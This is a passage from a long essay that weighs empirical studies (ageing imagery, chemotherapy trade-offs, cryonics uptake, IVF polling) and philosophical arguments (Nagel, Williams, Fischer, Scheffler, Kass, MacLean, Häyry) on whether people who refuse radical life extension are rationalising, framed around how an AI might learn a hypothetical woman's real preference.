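Ruth might also turn down the extra years because the woman living them doesn't feel like her. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, Tausen, Csordas and Macrae asked 229 people to suppose treatments had stopped their ageing, and then to picture themselves at work on a Monday morning, either at their present age, at 120 or at 150. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much the person they pictured felt like themselves. The average was 82 for the present age, 74 for 120 and 72 for 150, though the drop at 120 was just short of statistical significance. In a second study of 271 people, the averages were 82 for the present age, 67 for 201 and 70 for 501.

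The scenes at extreme ages were as vivid and as pleasant as the ones set in the present. These people could therefore picture a very long life without finding it horrible, but it felt a little less like their own. This fits an objection discussed by Bostrom and Ord: a large enough change might turn someone into a different person, so the original person would gain nothing from it. They answer that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

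The drop is modest, and the researchers compared great ages only with the present. Ruth, at 58, might feel just as distant from herself at 85 and still hope to reach that age. The researchers also did not report whether people who felt more distant from their future selves wanted shorter lives, and the explanation depends on that link.

In a third study, they asked students, online workers and 38 people at a life-extension conference in Berlin to imagine an average day at the age of 180. On how much they felt like themselves, the conference-goers scored about 15 points higher than the online workers and about 27 points higher than the students. They also pictured happier days. These feelings may be why they support life extension, or they may have thought about living to 180 for so long that it has become familiar. If familiarity is the cause, some of the public's reluctance might come from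 unfamiliarity rather than rationalisation, and might fade as the idea becomes more ordinary.

### What a comforting cause proves

People who accuse opponents of life extension of rationalising may be doing the same. If a reminder of death makes less religious people keener on life extension, and the prospect of life extension calms atheists, then fear could produce support as easily as refusal. People who are terrified of dying have an obvious motive to believe that medicine will save them. De Grey suggests that biologists call the defeat of ageing infeasible partly because taxpayers under the trance fund their work. A critic could just as fairly question de Grey's own funding and professional interest, since he led a foundation devoted to defeating ageing.

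None of this shows which side is right. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A mother may believe her son is innocent because she couldn't bear the alternative, and he may still be innocent. De Grey reports that his opponents argue that bad reasons for saying something don't rule out good ones. He dismisses this as all they have left, but they are correct, and he still has to answer the good reasons.

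A debunking argument can support the more limited conclusion that a view's popularity is no evidence that it is true. If people would have praised an 80-year lifespan however bad it was, their praise is no evidence that it is good, just as a mother's belief in her son's innocence is no evidence for a jury if she would have believed it whatever he had done. People who hold the view would then need arguments that hold up whether or not it is comforting. But the debunking argument requires evidence that the comfort produced the belief, and the experiments so far haven't provided it.

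Debunking works even less well against a preference, because "I don't want to live to 120" isn't true or false in the way that "he is innocent" is. Suppose that at ten, Ruth stopped wanting a very long life because she learned she couldn't have one. She may since have built her plans, friendships and religion around a life of ordinary length and be content with it. The origin of her preference is a reason to ask her again if the options change, but it doesn't make her contentment less real. People also learn to live without magical powers or a second youth, and few would call them irrational for no longer minding.

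### Findings that would confirm or refute the charge

Researchers could test whether people's reasons change while their refusal stays the same. They would ask people why they refuse life extension, then remove the stated objection and ask again. For example, they could promise equal access to those who objected that only the rich would benefit. If most people promptly found a new objection, rationalisation would be likely. If most accepted life extension, their original reason was probably sincere. A person who raises a second objection may have held both from the start, so the interviewer should collect all of someone's reasons before answering any.

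Selective arguments would be another sign of rationalisation. Someone who opposes life extension because of overpopulation but supports curing cancer and heart disease would need to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to those cures. Many people seem to be consistent when the objection is about nature. Americans who thought that life-prolonging medical advances interfere with the natural cycle of life were much less likely to tell Pew they would want the treatments. Their refusal looks like part of a wider view of medicine rather than an excuse made up for this one question.

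To test for adaptive preferences, experimenters could vary only how feasible the treatment seems. Half the participants would read that experts expect it within 20 years and half that experts think it impossible. Neither version would praise long life. In the imagery study's first two samples, people who thought life extension more likely also rated it more ethical, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.42. The adaptive preferences Elster describes would produce that pattern, but so would wishful thinking among enthusiasts. Random assignment would separate the two explanations. The best test would be whether people change their minds when a real treatment becomes available, as they sometimes do with other medicine.

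Researchers could also turn the reversal test into a simple experiment. They could ask one group whether life expectancy should rise by five years and another whether it should fall by five, and then ask people who reject both changes to explain why. If people gave reasons tied to the length itself, and kept to them in the scenario where the pollution clears, status quo bias would be a poor explanation. Status quo bias would be a better explanation if they had no reason, or if people told that the average was already 90 defended 90 just as firmly.

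The strongest evidence against the charge of rationalisation would be that people kept refusing a treatment they believed to be real, safe and free, gave the same reasons a year later, and feared death no more than people who accepted the treatment. Even then, someone could attribute the refusal to a very deep trance, and an AI could not rule that out by asking Ruth.

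## What people do when more life is on offer

If an AI can't tell from Ruth's answers how firm her refusal is, it might learn more from what she does. Nobody can give her forty extra years, but she will have other chances to take or decline more life. A doctor may one day offer her a harsh treatment that could add a few months. She already decides how much to spend on safety, and she could arrange to have her body frozen when she dies. If people who turn down decades in a survey will accept great suffering to live three more months in hospital, their refusals may not be a good guide to what they would choose.

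### Chemotherapy for a few more months

Slevin and colleagues (1990) asked 100 patients with newly diagnosed tumours at a London hospital, and 100 similar people without cancer, how large a benefit would make a harsh course of chemotherapy worthwhile. The typical healthy person wanted a 50 per cent chance of a cure, while the typical patient would accept 1 per cent. If the treatment could only prolong life, healthy people wanted two to five more years and patients wanted one. Forty-two per cent of the patients would have the treatment for three extra months, the smallest gain on offer, compared with 10 per cent of the healthy group.

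Healthy people may therefore underestimate how much they would put up with if they were ill. But the patients had come to the unit to be considered for chemotherapy, so people who had already decided against it were probably missing from the study. Slevin's team also compared separate groups of people, so they did not see anyone change their mind after falling ill.

A newer Swiss experiment, *Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Menges, Piatti and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. In it, 77 men with metastatic prostate cancer and 311 men who had never had cancer chose between imaginary treatments presented in pairs. If two treatments differed only by one year of survival, the odds of choosing the longer life would be about 3.3 to 1 for a typical patient (a preference weight of 1.20) and 1.8 to 1 for a typical man who had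 never had cancer (a weight of 0.59).

These weights come from the same kind of formula that preference learners use, so each one combines how much a man values survival with β, how reliably he chooses. The patients spent a median of 43 minutes on the questionnaire and the other men 21, so some of the difference in weights may arise because the patients answered more carefully.

Doctors are a useful comparison because they are mostly healthy but know what chemotherapy is like. One study in the review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* asked whether six months of chemotherapy would be worthwhile for one extra month of life. Forty-two per cent of patients and 18 per cent of doctors said yes. When the gain was six months, 79 per cent of patients and 86 per cent of doctors said yes. In *Patient and Clinician Perspectives on Clinically-Meaningful Outcomes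 in Advanced Pancreatic Cancer*, 47 per cent of patients and 9 per cent of clinicians would accept severe side effects for the smallest gain they thought worth having.

Comparing how much people would pay for extra life can be misleading. *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment* estimates that kidney cancer patients would pay about €13,059 for an extra month of life and oncologists €1,657. But the patients would also pay 11 times as much as the oncologists to avoid side effects. The oncologists would accept a slightly higher risk of side effects for an extra month than the patients would. The patients seem to have been willing to pay more mainly because they cared less about the money.

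For *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) interviewed 81 Americans who had already had chemotherapy. Only 22 per cent would choose it over supportive care for three more months of life, about the most it could then offer, but 68 per cent would choose it if it relieved their symptoms without prolonging life. One patient would have accepted it for one extra week of life, in case somebody discovered a cure, while another would have refused it even for two more years because she had lived a full life and did not want anything to spoil the time she had left.

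An AI that learned from these patients' medical records would conclude that all 81 wanted chemotherapy. But only a quarter could remember a doctor mentioning supportive care as an alternative. Some may have changed their minds because of the side effects, and others may never have known they had a choice.

### Whether people want more time as they age

Someone who says at 58 that she wants to live to 90 might reach 89 in good health and want to reach 95. To find out how common this is, researchers have to follow the same people for years. Rupprecht found that ideal lifespans were stable, but had data covering at most four years. Older people's ideals were slightly higher, perhaps because people revise the figure as they approach it. But people in worse health wanted shorter lives, so growing older may raise the ideal while the illnesses that come with age lower it.

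People who want shorter lives also behave differently. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* followed 39,902 Japanese adults, aged 40 to 64 at the start, for about 25 years. At the start, a third wanted to live as long as possible, 55 per cent thought an average lifespan was enough, and 12 per cent said their lives could be shorter than that. This last group was more likely to smoke and skip breakfast, and walked less. Their death rate was 12 per cent higher than that of people who wanted the longest lives, and their suicide rate was about twice as high. Lifestyle accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the difference in deaths.

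These answers evidently meant something, but a smoker who expects to die early might say a short life is enough because he doesn't want to give up cigarettes, which would make his wish an adaptive preference. The researchers also asked about desired lifespan only once, so they could not tell whether people wanted more time as they aged.

*To Live or Die* reports interviews with 121 Portuguese centenarians who had no severe cognitive impairment. Thirty-one per cent wanted to live longer, 31 per cent did not and 38 per cent took no clear position, mostly leaving the matter to God. Those who wanted to live longer often mentioned their families, and one hoped to see a grandson graduate. Those who did not complained of boredom, uselessness, loneliness and pain. Centenarians were more likely to want to live longer if they had good health, less pain and someone to confide in. A treatment that slowed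 ageing might relieve pain, but it would not necessarily give people someone to confide in.

Decisions about life-sustaining treatment also change. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans who had said whether their living wills limited such treatment. About one in eight changed their preference within eight years. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* found that frail older people considered extending life less important than their other wishes about care, and that this preference was less stable than the others. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, reviewed 39 studies of such changes and found little research on people over 80.

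Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 5,373 Americans with an average age of 77 and found that 69 per cent would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain (*Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*). This resembles the public's reluctance to accept extra years of frailty, but it doesn't show what the same people would do if offered extra years in good health.

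### What people pay to avoid dying

Economists study smaller decisions, such as whether to buy a safer car or take a dangerous job for higher pay. Suppose Ruth pays $500 for a safety feature that reduces her risk of dying by 1 in 20,000. If 20,000 people did the same, they would together spend $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life:

$$\text{value of a statistical life} = \frac{\text{amount paid}}{\text{reduction in the risk of death}} = \frac{\$500}{1/20{,}000} = \$10\text{ million}$$

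The $10 million figure measures how Ruth trades money against a small risk. It doesn't mean she would sell her life for that amount. American government agencies use figures of around this size to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair used this approach in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (2021) to estimate what slower ageing would be worth to Americans. They valued a slowdown that added one year to life expectancy at $38 trillion, and one that added ten years at $367 trillion. In 2013, Dana Goldman and colleagues had estimated that a gain of 2.2 years would be worth $7.1 trillion over fifty years. The figures depend heavily on whose gains the economists count and how they value future years.

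Even so, they don't show that people who refuse life extension secretly want it. Ruth buys the safety feature to avoid dying at 58, and she could still want to die at 90. To put a value on years beyond 90, economists have to assume she would keep valuing healthy years in much the same way. Someone who thinks a good life should end at about 90 rejects that assumption, and her car purchases can't show she is wrong. Scott and his colleagues also concluded that making existing lives healthier would be worth more than making them longer, which agrees with what many people say in surveys.

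### Cryonics and longevity drugs

Cryonics, or cryopreservation, is the closest thing to radical life extension that people can already sign up for. After a person's legal death, a company cools the body to −196 °C in the hope that future doctors can revive it. Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, surveyed 249 Swiss adults and found that 20 per cent had signed up or were interested in doing so. The lead author works for Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that provides the service, and the questionnaire opened with a fairly favourable description of cryopreservation.

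Hardly anyone acts on this interest. Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide have been cryopreserved and about 3,100 Americans have arranged to be. They also cite a survey of American internet users in which 6 per cent said they had decided to do it. Six per cent of all American adults would be about 16 million people, roughly 5,000 times the number who have arranged it. An AI should therefore be cautious about a "yes" to life extension as well as a "no".

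The low uptake does not show that people want to die. Only 16 per cent of the Swiss respondents thought there was a good chance that cryopreservation would eventually work, and those who did were more open to it. Openness was not clearly related to wanting a much longer life. The procedure costs around $200,000. If Ruth valued her life at $10 million and was as keen to live in the future as she is to live now, a 2 per cent chance of revival would be worth that price. She might still not sign up because she thinks the chance is far smaller, dreads waking up among strangers, or has never looked into it. Fewer than 4 per cent of the Swiss sample knew roughly what the procedure cost.

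Few people take existing drugs in the hope of living longer either. In 2023, Matt Kaeberlein and colleagues reported on 333 people who took rapamycin for this purpose. A third of the Singapore sample were willing to take existing medicines for their health. But no drug has yet been proven to lengthen life, so people who decline existing ones may just be cautious, and might still take a drug that had passed its trials.

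### When the public changes its mind

Supporters of life extension sometimes predict that opposition will disappear once a treatment exists, as it mostly did with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said IVF was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll that August, 60 per cent of Americans were in favour of IVF and 28 per cent were against it, and about half said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. By 2024, 82 per cent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable.

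The pollsters asked different questions, and attitudes to sex and religion changed a great deal in the 1970s, so Louise Brown's birth may account for only part of the shift. But people could see that she was healthy, which answered one of their main fears. Doctors also change their minds when a treatment improves. According to *Would oncologists want chemotherapy if they had non small cell lung cancer*, the number of oncologists who would choose chemotherapy for themselves at least doubled as it became more effective and less toxic.

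Opposition does not always fade. American cities began adding fluoride to drinking water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and campaigners have fought it ever since. Utah banned it in 2025. One difference from IVF is that fluoride goes to everyone who drinks the water, not just those who want it. Opposition to human cloning has also lasted. In 2001, 88 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was morally wrong, and more than four in five still thought so two decades later. But nobody has offered people cloning, so it isn't evidence of how people respond once a technology is available.

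People could decline a treatment for ageing, as they can decline IVF. However, it would take decades to show that the treatment let people live to 120 in good health, and even longer to settle worries about overpopulation or ageing dictators. IVF also gave couples a child, which most of them already wanted. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, persuaded people who had doubted IVF. A healthy 100-year-old who looked 60 might likewise persuade people who refuse life extension because they fear frailty, but she would not persuade those who don't want the extra years at all.

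### One more day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, gives an argument for immortality in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. His hero wants to live one more day, expects to want the same tomorrow, and concludes by mathematical induction that he wants to live forever. The argument has some force because most healthy people would be horrified to learn they would die tonight, and it is hard to name a future date on which they would be glad to hear it. The philosopher MacLean (2024) calls the desire to live one of the few that "does not diminish as we get more of it".

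But the conclusion doesn't follow. Let *W*ₜ(*A*) mean that on day *t* a person wants *A*, and let *L*ₙ mean that she is alive on day *n*. The argument moves from the first of these claims to the second:

$$W_t(L_{t+1}) \text{ for every day } t \quad\not\Rightarrow\quad W_0(L_1 \text{ and } L_2 \text{ and } L_3 \text{ and so on forever})$$

A person can want one more day, every day, without ever wanting an endless life, just as a reader can want to turn every page without wanting a novel that never ends. Mistaking the daily wish for a wish to live forever is what the philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls the immortalist fallacy. *Can the mind stay young forever?* (2013), a blog post about his work, quotes A. W. Moore's version of the point: "I might never want to die without wanting never to die."

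The premise may also be false. Some of the Portuguese centenarians did not want to live longer, though often because of troubles that better health or company might relieve. A wish can also be almost constant without lasting forever. Suppose Ruth has a 1 in 20,000 chance each morning of deciding she has had enough. She would be 99.995 per cent likely to want another day each morning, but she would have an even chance of deciding she had had enough within 38 years.

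*Can the mind stay young forever?* replies to Hauskeller that most supporters of life extension oppose involuntary death and don't want to make anyone live forever, a distinction Hauskeller eventually acknowledges. The "one more day" argument works better as a reason to keep open the option of living longer. If Ruth will probably want to reach 91 when she is 90, she has a reason to take a treatment that would let her decide then, even if she doesn't want to live forever now. But she might still prefer a life with a natural end to one in which she had to choose when to stop, and her wishes at 90 don't automatically overrule her wishes at 58.

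### Fear, family and the doctor's default

People also choose treatment for reasons that have little to do with how much they value extra time, such as fear. In two samples of adults, Rupprecht and colleagues found that people who feared death more wanted longer lives, while those who feared illness or loneliness in old age, but not death, wanted especially short ones. A frightened patient who accepts chemotherapy for a 1 per cent chance of a cure may be showing what she most deeply wants, or may be panicking. Slevin's team asked 50 of their patients again three months after treatment began and found no significant change in their answers. This is some evidence against panic, though the patients may still have been frightened by then.

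Some patients also choose treatment because they misunderstand it. Rabow (2014), in *Chemotherapy near the end of life*, notes that most patients with metastatic cancer choose palliative chemotherapy, which isn't meant to cure them, but that most do not clearly understand its purpose. A patient who expects a cure has not shown that she would accept the side effects for a few extra weeks.

Relatives and doctors influence the decision too. Patients may accept treatment because refusing would feel like abandoning their children, and *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* lists family influence among the reasons patients' wishes changed over time. The NHS's *Chemotherapy Use Performance Status and Quality of Life* quotes commentators who say that many cancer patients feel "immense pressure" to continue treatment, even when their oncologists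 are honest about its limits. The commentators suggest that the default should be no active treatment when an oncologist expects a patient to die within six months.

If a hospital adopted that default, many patients would probably go along with it, as others now go along with chemotherapy. An AI that read the hospital's records would see demand for extra life fall sharply within a year, even if no patient valued life less. Habit has a similar effect outside the hospital. Ruth may skip her blood pressure tablets for years because she keeps forgetting them, and she would be surprised to hear that she had chosen a shorter life.

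## Philosophical arguments that a longer life would not be better

Ruth's answer and habits don't show whether refusing would be reasonable. Suppose she reads about geroscience, expects to be healthy at 115, believes everyone could have the treatment and fears death no more than her neighbours do. She thinks about it for a year and still says no. Several philosophers have given arguments that might support her, but most were writing about living forever, and Ruth is being offered a life of 120 years.

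"Living forever" can mean different things. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, distinguishes a life that cannot end, even if the person wants it to, from lives that could still end by accident or by choice. He finds that most supporters of life extension want a life that can end. Rantanen complains in *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality* that many authors treat a very long life and an immortal one as the same thing.

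### Death as the loss of good years

The usual case for a longer life starts from an account of why death is bad. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that there is nothing unpleasant about being dead, and that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought. People can suffer a loss without feeling it. Nagel imagines an intelligent man who suffers a brain injury and becomes as contented as a baby. The man doesn't mind, but we pity him because of the life he would otherwise have had. On this account,

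$$\text{loss from dying} = V(\text{the life she would have had}) - V(\text{the life she had})$$

where *V* is how good a life is for the person who lives it.

Nagel thinks *V* normally rises with time. He writes that Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert simply because Bach lived longer. But the formula alone doesn't settle whether Ruth would gain from reaching 120. She loses a great deal by dying at 85 if every healthy year adds to *V*, but nothing if *V* stops rising once she has lived a full life. In that case, she could agree with Nagel about why death is bad and still refuse the treatment.

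Nagel considers the objection that death at the usual age may be no misfortune for a human being, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. He answers that a mole has never known sight, whereas we know from living what death takes away. Seen from outside, a human life has a natural limit of about a hundred years, but people don't experience their own futures as limited in this way. He also argues that a bad thing is no less bad for being normal. If everyone had to die after six months of agony, the agony would hurt just as much. If people normally lived for a thousand years, he writes, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are it may just be "a more widespread tragedy". In his view, dying at 24 is worse than dying at 82, but dying at 82, or even at 806, may still be terrible. He leaves open whether there is a limit to how much life it would be good to have.

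### Bernard Williams and the Makropulos case

The English philosopher Bernard Williams agreed that death usually harms the person who dies, but he argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. By the time of the play, she has spent 300 years at the biological age of 42 (Mitchell-Yellin, 2021). She is bored and indifferent to everyone, and declines to take the elixir again.

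Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Ruth wants her dentist to be gentle next month, but only because she expects to be alive then. Williams calls this a conditional desire, and it gives her no reason to stay alive. Ruth's wish to see her granddaughter grow up does give her a reason, so he calls it a categorical desire. He thinks people die too early if they still have categorical desires and too late if they have outlived them.

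An endless life would be worth wanting for Ruth only if she would be the one living it and it would appeal to the aims she has now. If her character stays much the same, she will care about a limited range of things, and given endless time she will have done all of them or lost interest in them. Like Elina, she will then have no categorical desires left. If her character keeps changing, it will keep producing new desires. The woman alive in the year 5000 may be busy and happy, but her aims would mean nothing to Ruth today, who has no more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's. Williams concludes that Ruth has no reason to want to live forever.

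Over shorter periods, Williams's theory favours life extension. If Ruth is 85 and her granddaughter is still at school, she has a categorical desire that death would frustrate. The argument counts against a longer life only once such desires run out, and nobody knows when that would be. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* estimates that it would take at least many thousands of years. Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* quotes a much lower figure from Elina: "A hundred, a hundred thirty years maybe". If that were true of people in general, Williams's argument would apply to Ruth's offer, but a line from a play is not evidence that it is.

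### Can pleasures last forever?

In 1994, the American philosopher John Martin Fischer challenged the claim that a longer life would become boring. *Against Professional Philosophy* (2020) explains that he distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again, but good food and music keep pleasing people who don't have them too often. Someone who drank six smoothies in an afternoon would soon hate them, but might enjoy one on most afternoons for years. Fischer sees no reason why well-spaced pleasures should ever run out.

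A defender of Williams can accept all this and reply that smoothies are not Ruth's reason for staying alive. In *Longevity*, MacLean says the same about beach holidays. Someone may look forward to one every summer, but she wants it only on the assumption that she will be alive. Repeatable pleasures might therefore have saved Elina from boredom without giving her a reason to take the elixir again. MacLean still agrees with Fischer about boredom, and expects that people could enjoy *Pride and Prejudice* forever if they waited long enough between readings.

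A better reply is that some categorical desires can never be completely satisfied. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who lives to find out how the universe works and is unlikely ever to finish. The desire to love other people may be similar. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish a person's desire to taste a warm cookie from her desire that her child enjoy one. Children grow up and have children of their own, and this gives a person new people to have such desires about. *Is Immortality Desirable?* also suggests that people might forget they had satisfied a desire and satisfy it again. Forgetting that much could bring back Williams's worry about identity, though people already do this on a small scale when they reread a novel after 20 years.

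*Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that Williams's side applies a double standard. Doctors fill in insurance forms and teachers mark exams, and nobody thinks the boredom makes their lives meaningless, so an immortal life shouldn't have to be free of boredom either. The philosopher August Gorman has tried to restate Williams's argument using the same standard for mortal and immortal lives. This version supports a weaker conclusion, that some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is frightening if a person could never choose to die, but much less so if she could. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, and this is hard to dispute because the oldest person on record died at 122.

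### Would she still be the same person?

The claim about changing character is even weaker for a life of 120 years. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, argues that people already live with a limited horizon. They try to keep their plans and commitments consistent over some stretch of years around the present, and this stretch moves forward as they age. At 18, Ruth could not have cared about the things that matter to her at 58, but this change never gave her a reason to stop living during those 40 years. Ferrero sees no point at which a series of such overlapping stretches would have to end.

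Ferrero concedes that we may have no idea what we would be like in the very distant future. His reply shows that Ruth would probably have a reason at each stage to continue to the next, which is all she needs if she can decide as she goes. But it doesn't quite give her a reason *now* to want to be alive in the year 5000. At 120 she would be 62 years older than she is today, and most people who reach 80 have already changed over a span that long. In the imagery experiments by Tausen and colleagues, people who pictured themselves at 120 or 150 felt only a little less like themselves.

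### Do choices need a time limit?

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that immortality would undermine the things we value, whether or not it bored us, and concludes that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all". Danaher sets out three grounds for this view. First, we judge success by stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement at five but not at 40. Second, ideas such as danger, safety, illness and health get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. Third, because our time is limited, choosing one thing means giving up another. Someone who becomes a nurse instead of a cellist shows what matters more to her. With endless time she could do both in turn, and would never need to set priorities.

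Ferrero replies that choices matter because opportunities are scarce, and that death is only one cause of this scarcity. An immortal woman who accepts a job in Lisbon still cannot spend that year with her five-year-old son in Leeds, and he will be five only once, however long she lives. Immortals could also suffer pain, disappointment and betrayal, so they would still need comfort and loyalty from each other. Scheffler may be right that their values would differ from ours, but it doesn't follow that they would have none.

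Scheffler argues against a life that cannot end. Danaher thinks that part of the argument also applies to people who could die but were safe from illness and accidents, since they too would have less use for ideas like danger. Very little of it applies to a life of 120 years. Ruth would have 50% more time than she has now, and would still have to choose how to use it. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, Scheffler thinks people need a "moderate scarcity" of time to value things, but his theory does not imply that 80 years is moderate and 120 too many. Gorman (2022), in *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life*, adds that a life can be more or less recognisably human, so a somewhat longer life need not lose its human character all at once.

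In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler calls it reasonable to fear death. He also argues that our confidence in what we value depends far more on other people living after us than on our own survival.

### Leon Kass on tennis, courage and children

Leon Kass applies his argument to much smaller extensions. In his 2001 First Things essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, he asks whether even 20 more years would increase the pleasures of life in proportion. He wonders whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games, and what would be left for someone who had run Microsoft for a quarter of a century. He also thinks that a limit on our time makes us serious, that we love beautiful things more because they and we will not last, and that people can show courage only if they have a life to lose. He finds Homer's immortal gods shallow, and he admires Odysseus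 for turning down a goddess's offer of immortality so that he can go home to his mortal wife.

The tennis example depends on people filling the extra years with more of the same. A player who retires at 35 usually does something else, and with 20 more years she could do another thing after that. Kass's points about seriousness, love and courage depend on people dying, and someone who expects to live to 120 still expects to die. A firefighter who could live to 120 risks losing more years than one who could live to 80, so if anything she shows more courage. Kass exempts the desire for understanding, for which a longer life "might be simply a boon", and the best friendships. He calls these exceptions rare, but they are among the things people most often say they want more time for.

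Some opponents of life extension also doubt his account of seriousness. Daniel Callahan, who thought nature was right to make us die, said at 75 that knowing he would die had not made him think more seriously about life. *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, in Bioethics Today, quotes him as also denying that being human depends on how long we live.

Kass also argues that physical decline helps people accept death. He quotes the French essayist Montaigne, who noticed that illness made him cling less to life and hoped that old age would let him go gently. If people stayed vigorous to the end, Kass says, every death would come as a shock and they would long to postpone it further. He may well be right about the psychology. But the argument counts equally against curing arthritis in people who will die at the usual age, as Kass recognizes, and few people would refuse that cure to make death easier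 to accept.

Kass's final argument is that the old must make way for the young. Children are "life's answer to mortality", and if they are to flourish, their parents "must wither and give ground". He thinks that wanting to stay young is in principle hostile to children. This is unfair to a great-grandmother who wants the extra decades to help bring up the family, and some people could give ground by retiring. Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025) defend a gentler version in *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*. They accept that the case for life extension is weighty, but argue that for many people, giving themselves to others is what makes life meaningful, and that accepting limits can enrich this. Someone who agrees might reasonably decline to live past a natural lifespan, whether the alternative is 120 years or 1,000. They need only show that a loving person could sensibly make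 this choice, which is a weaker claim than Kass's that mortality is a blessing for everyone, "whether he knows it or not".

### Douglas MacLean on a full life

MacLean's argument fits Ruth's offer best, because he sets immortality aside and considers an extra 20 to 50 years in good health. He grants that old people may enjoy those years and have good reasons to want them, but he denies that the years would make their lives as a whole more valuable. Nobody mourning a friend regrets that he had a toothache 20 years earlier, and one more weekend at the beach matters just as little. If Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, Tillie's extra six years make no difference to our judgement of them. Achievements do count, but mainly when they add something new. Manet's last flower paintings, made while he was dying in pain, rank among his greatest and are unlike his other work. Finding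 one more Rembrandt self-portrait doesn't make Rembrandt a greater painter. In Nagel's formula, *V* is usually flat after a full life.

One of MacLean's own examples suggests that the value of extra time may start to rise again. Two weeks in Spain can be a complete holiday, he says, and a third week would not make it a better one. But three months or a year would be a different kind of trip, with different goals. Forty extra healthy years look more like the year in Spain than like the third week. Ruth could train as an architect at 70, practise for 30 years and see people living in the houses she designed. His argument is therefore more convincing for five or ten extra years than for the upper end of the range he considers.

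MacLean then asks whether governments should try to lengthen lives. He imagines two worlds with the same constant population. In World A everyone lives 80 healthy years and in World B everyone lives 100. If each world has 80 million people, World A has a million births a year and World B has 800,000, so over five centuries 100 million more people get to live in World A. MacLean expects World A to be livelier, just as universities gain from hiring younger staff with newer ideas. He concludes that longevity in itself has no value and that public money should go elsewhere.

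An interest can be worth public money even if satisfying it doesn't make a whole life more valuable. MacLean says that a toothache doesn't make a life less valuable, yet few people think dentistry is a waste. His case against funding therefore has to rest on the claim that a younger society is better, which he supports with little more than the comparison with universities. Most of Savulescu's British respondents, asked about a related choice, preferred fewer people living to 100 over many more living to 75.

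MacLean also admits that our idea of a full life depends on how long people usually live. But he argues that since 80 years is a full life by standards we find reasonable, we have no reason to change the standards. The reversal test applies to this argument, because people who usually lived to 60 or to 120 could say the same of their own standards.

None of this gives Ruth a reason to refuse the treatment. MacLean says outright that living longer is not bad and that he would not stop anyone from doing so. He offers her reassurance. If she declines the treatment after a full life, she gives up years she might have enjoyed, but she need not think her life was worse for ending at 85.

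### Serenity and Häyry's three views

The disagreement between Nagel and MacLean over whether good years add up also appears in *Considerable Life Extension and Three Views on the Meaning of Life* (Häyry, 2011). Häyry imagines a doctor telling a patient about a new treatment that stops ageing and would probably let him live to a thousand. Philosophers such as John Harris and Jonathan Glover think more life is better as long as it is worth living, so they would have the patient accept. Kass and Michael Sandel, who find meaning in respecting the limits of human nature, would have him hesitate. Häyry adds the view of the Greek philosopher Epicurus that the good life is one of *ataraxia*, or peace of mind, and that someone who has reached it has nothing further to gain.

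Häyry reports that whenever he presented this paper, someone in the audience asked why many serene days would not be better than one. He answers that peace of mind might prove fragile. If a person who had built it up over a lifetime lived on, lost it and could never recover it, he would have missed the chance to go out "on a high note." Häyry does not expect this to convince everyone. The argument gives a reason to stop living only if the risk of losing one's serenity outweighs the prospect of keeping it, and a calm, healthy person might think the odds of keeping it are good.

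The Epicurean view also implies more than most people who reject life extension believe. If peace of mind completes a life, a serene woman of 35 would lose nothing by dying tonight, yet most people who don't want to live to 120 still hope to reach 85 or 90. Häyry's answer suits a person with no dependants and no unfinished public duties, and Epicurus advised people to avoid both. For that person, the answer applies equally well to dying at 60 and dying at 1,000.

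### Accepting mortality without choosing death

Supporters of life extension tell people who dread a tedious old age that they can stop living when they have had enough. In her April 2026 essay *Should we want to die?*, the philosopher Iskra Fileva argues that "having a choice to live longer is better than not having that choice". She points out that our attitudes to death conflict. We admire people who accept that they must die and distrust those who try to postpone death by centuries, yet we are uneasy when someone chooses to die on a particular day.

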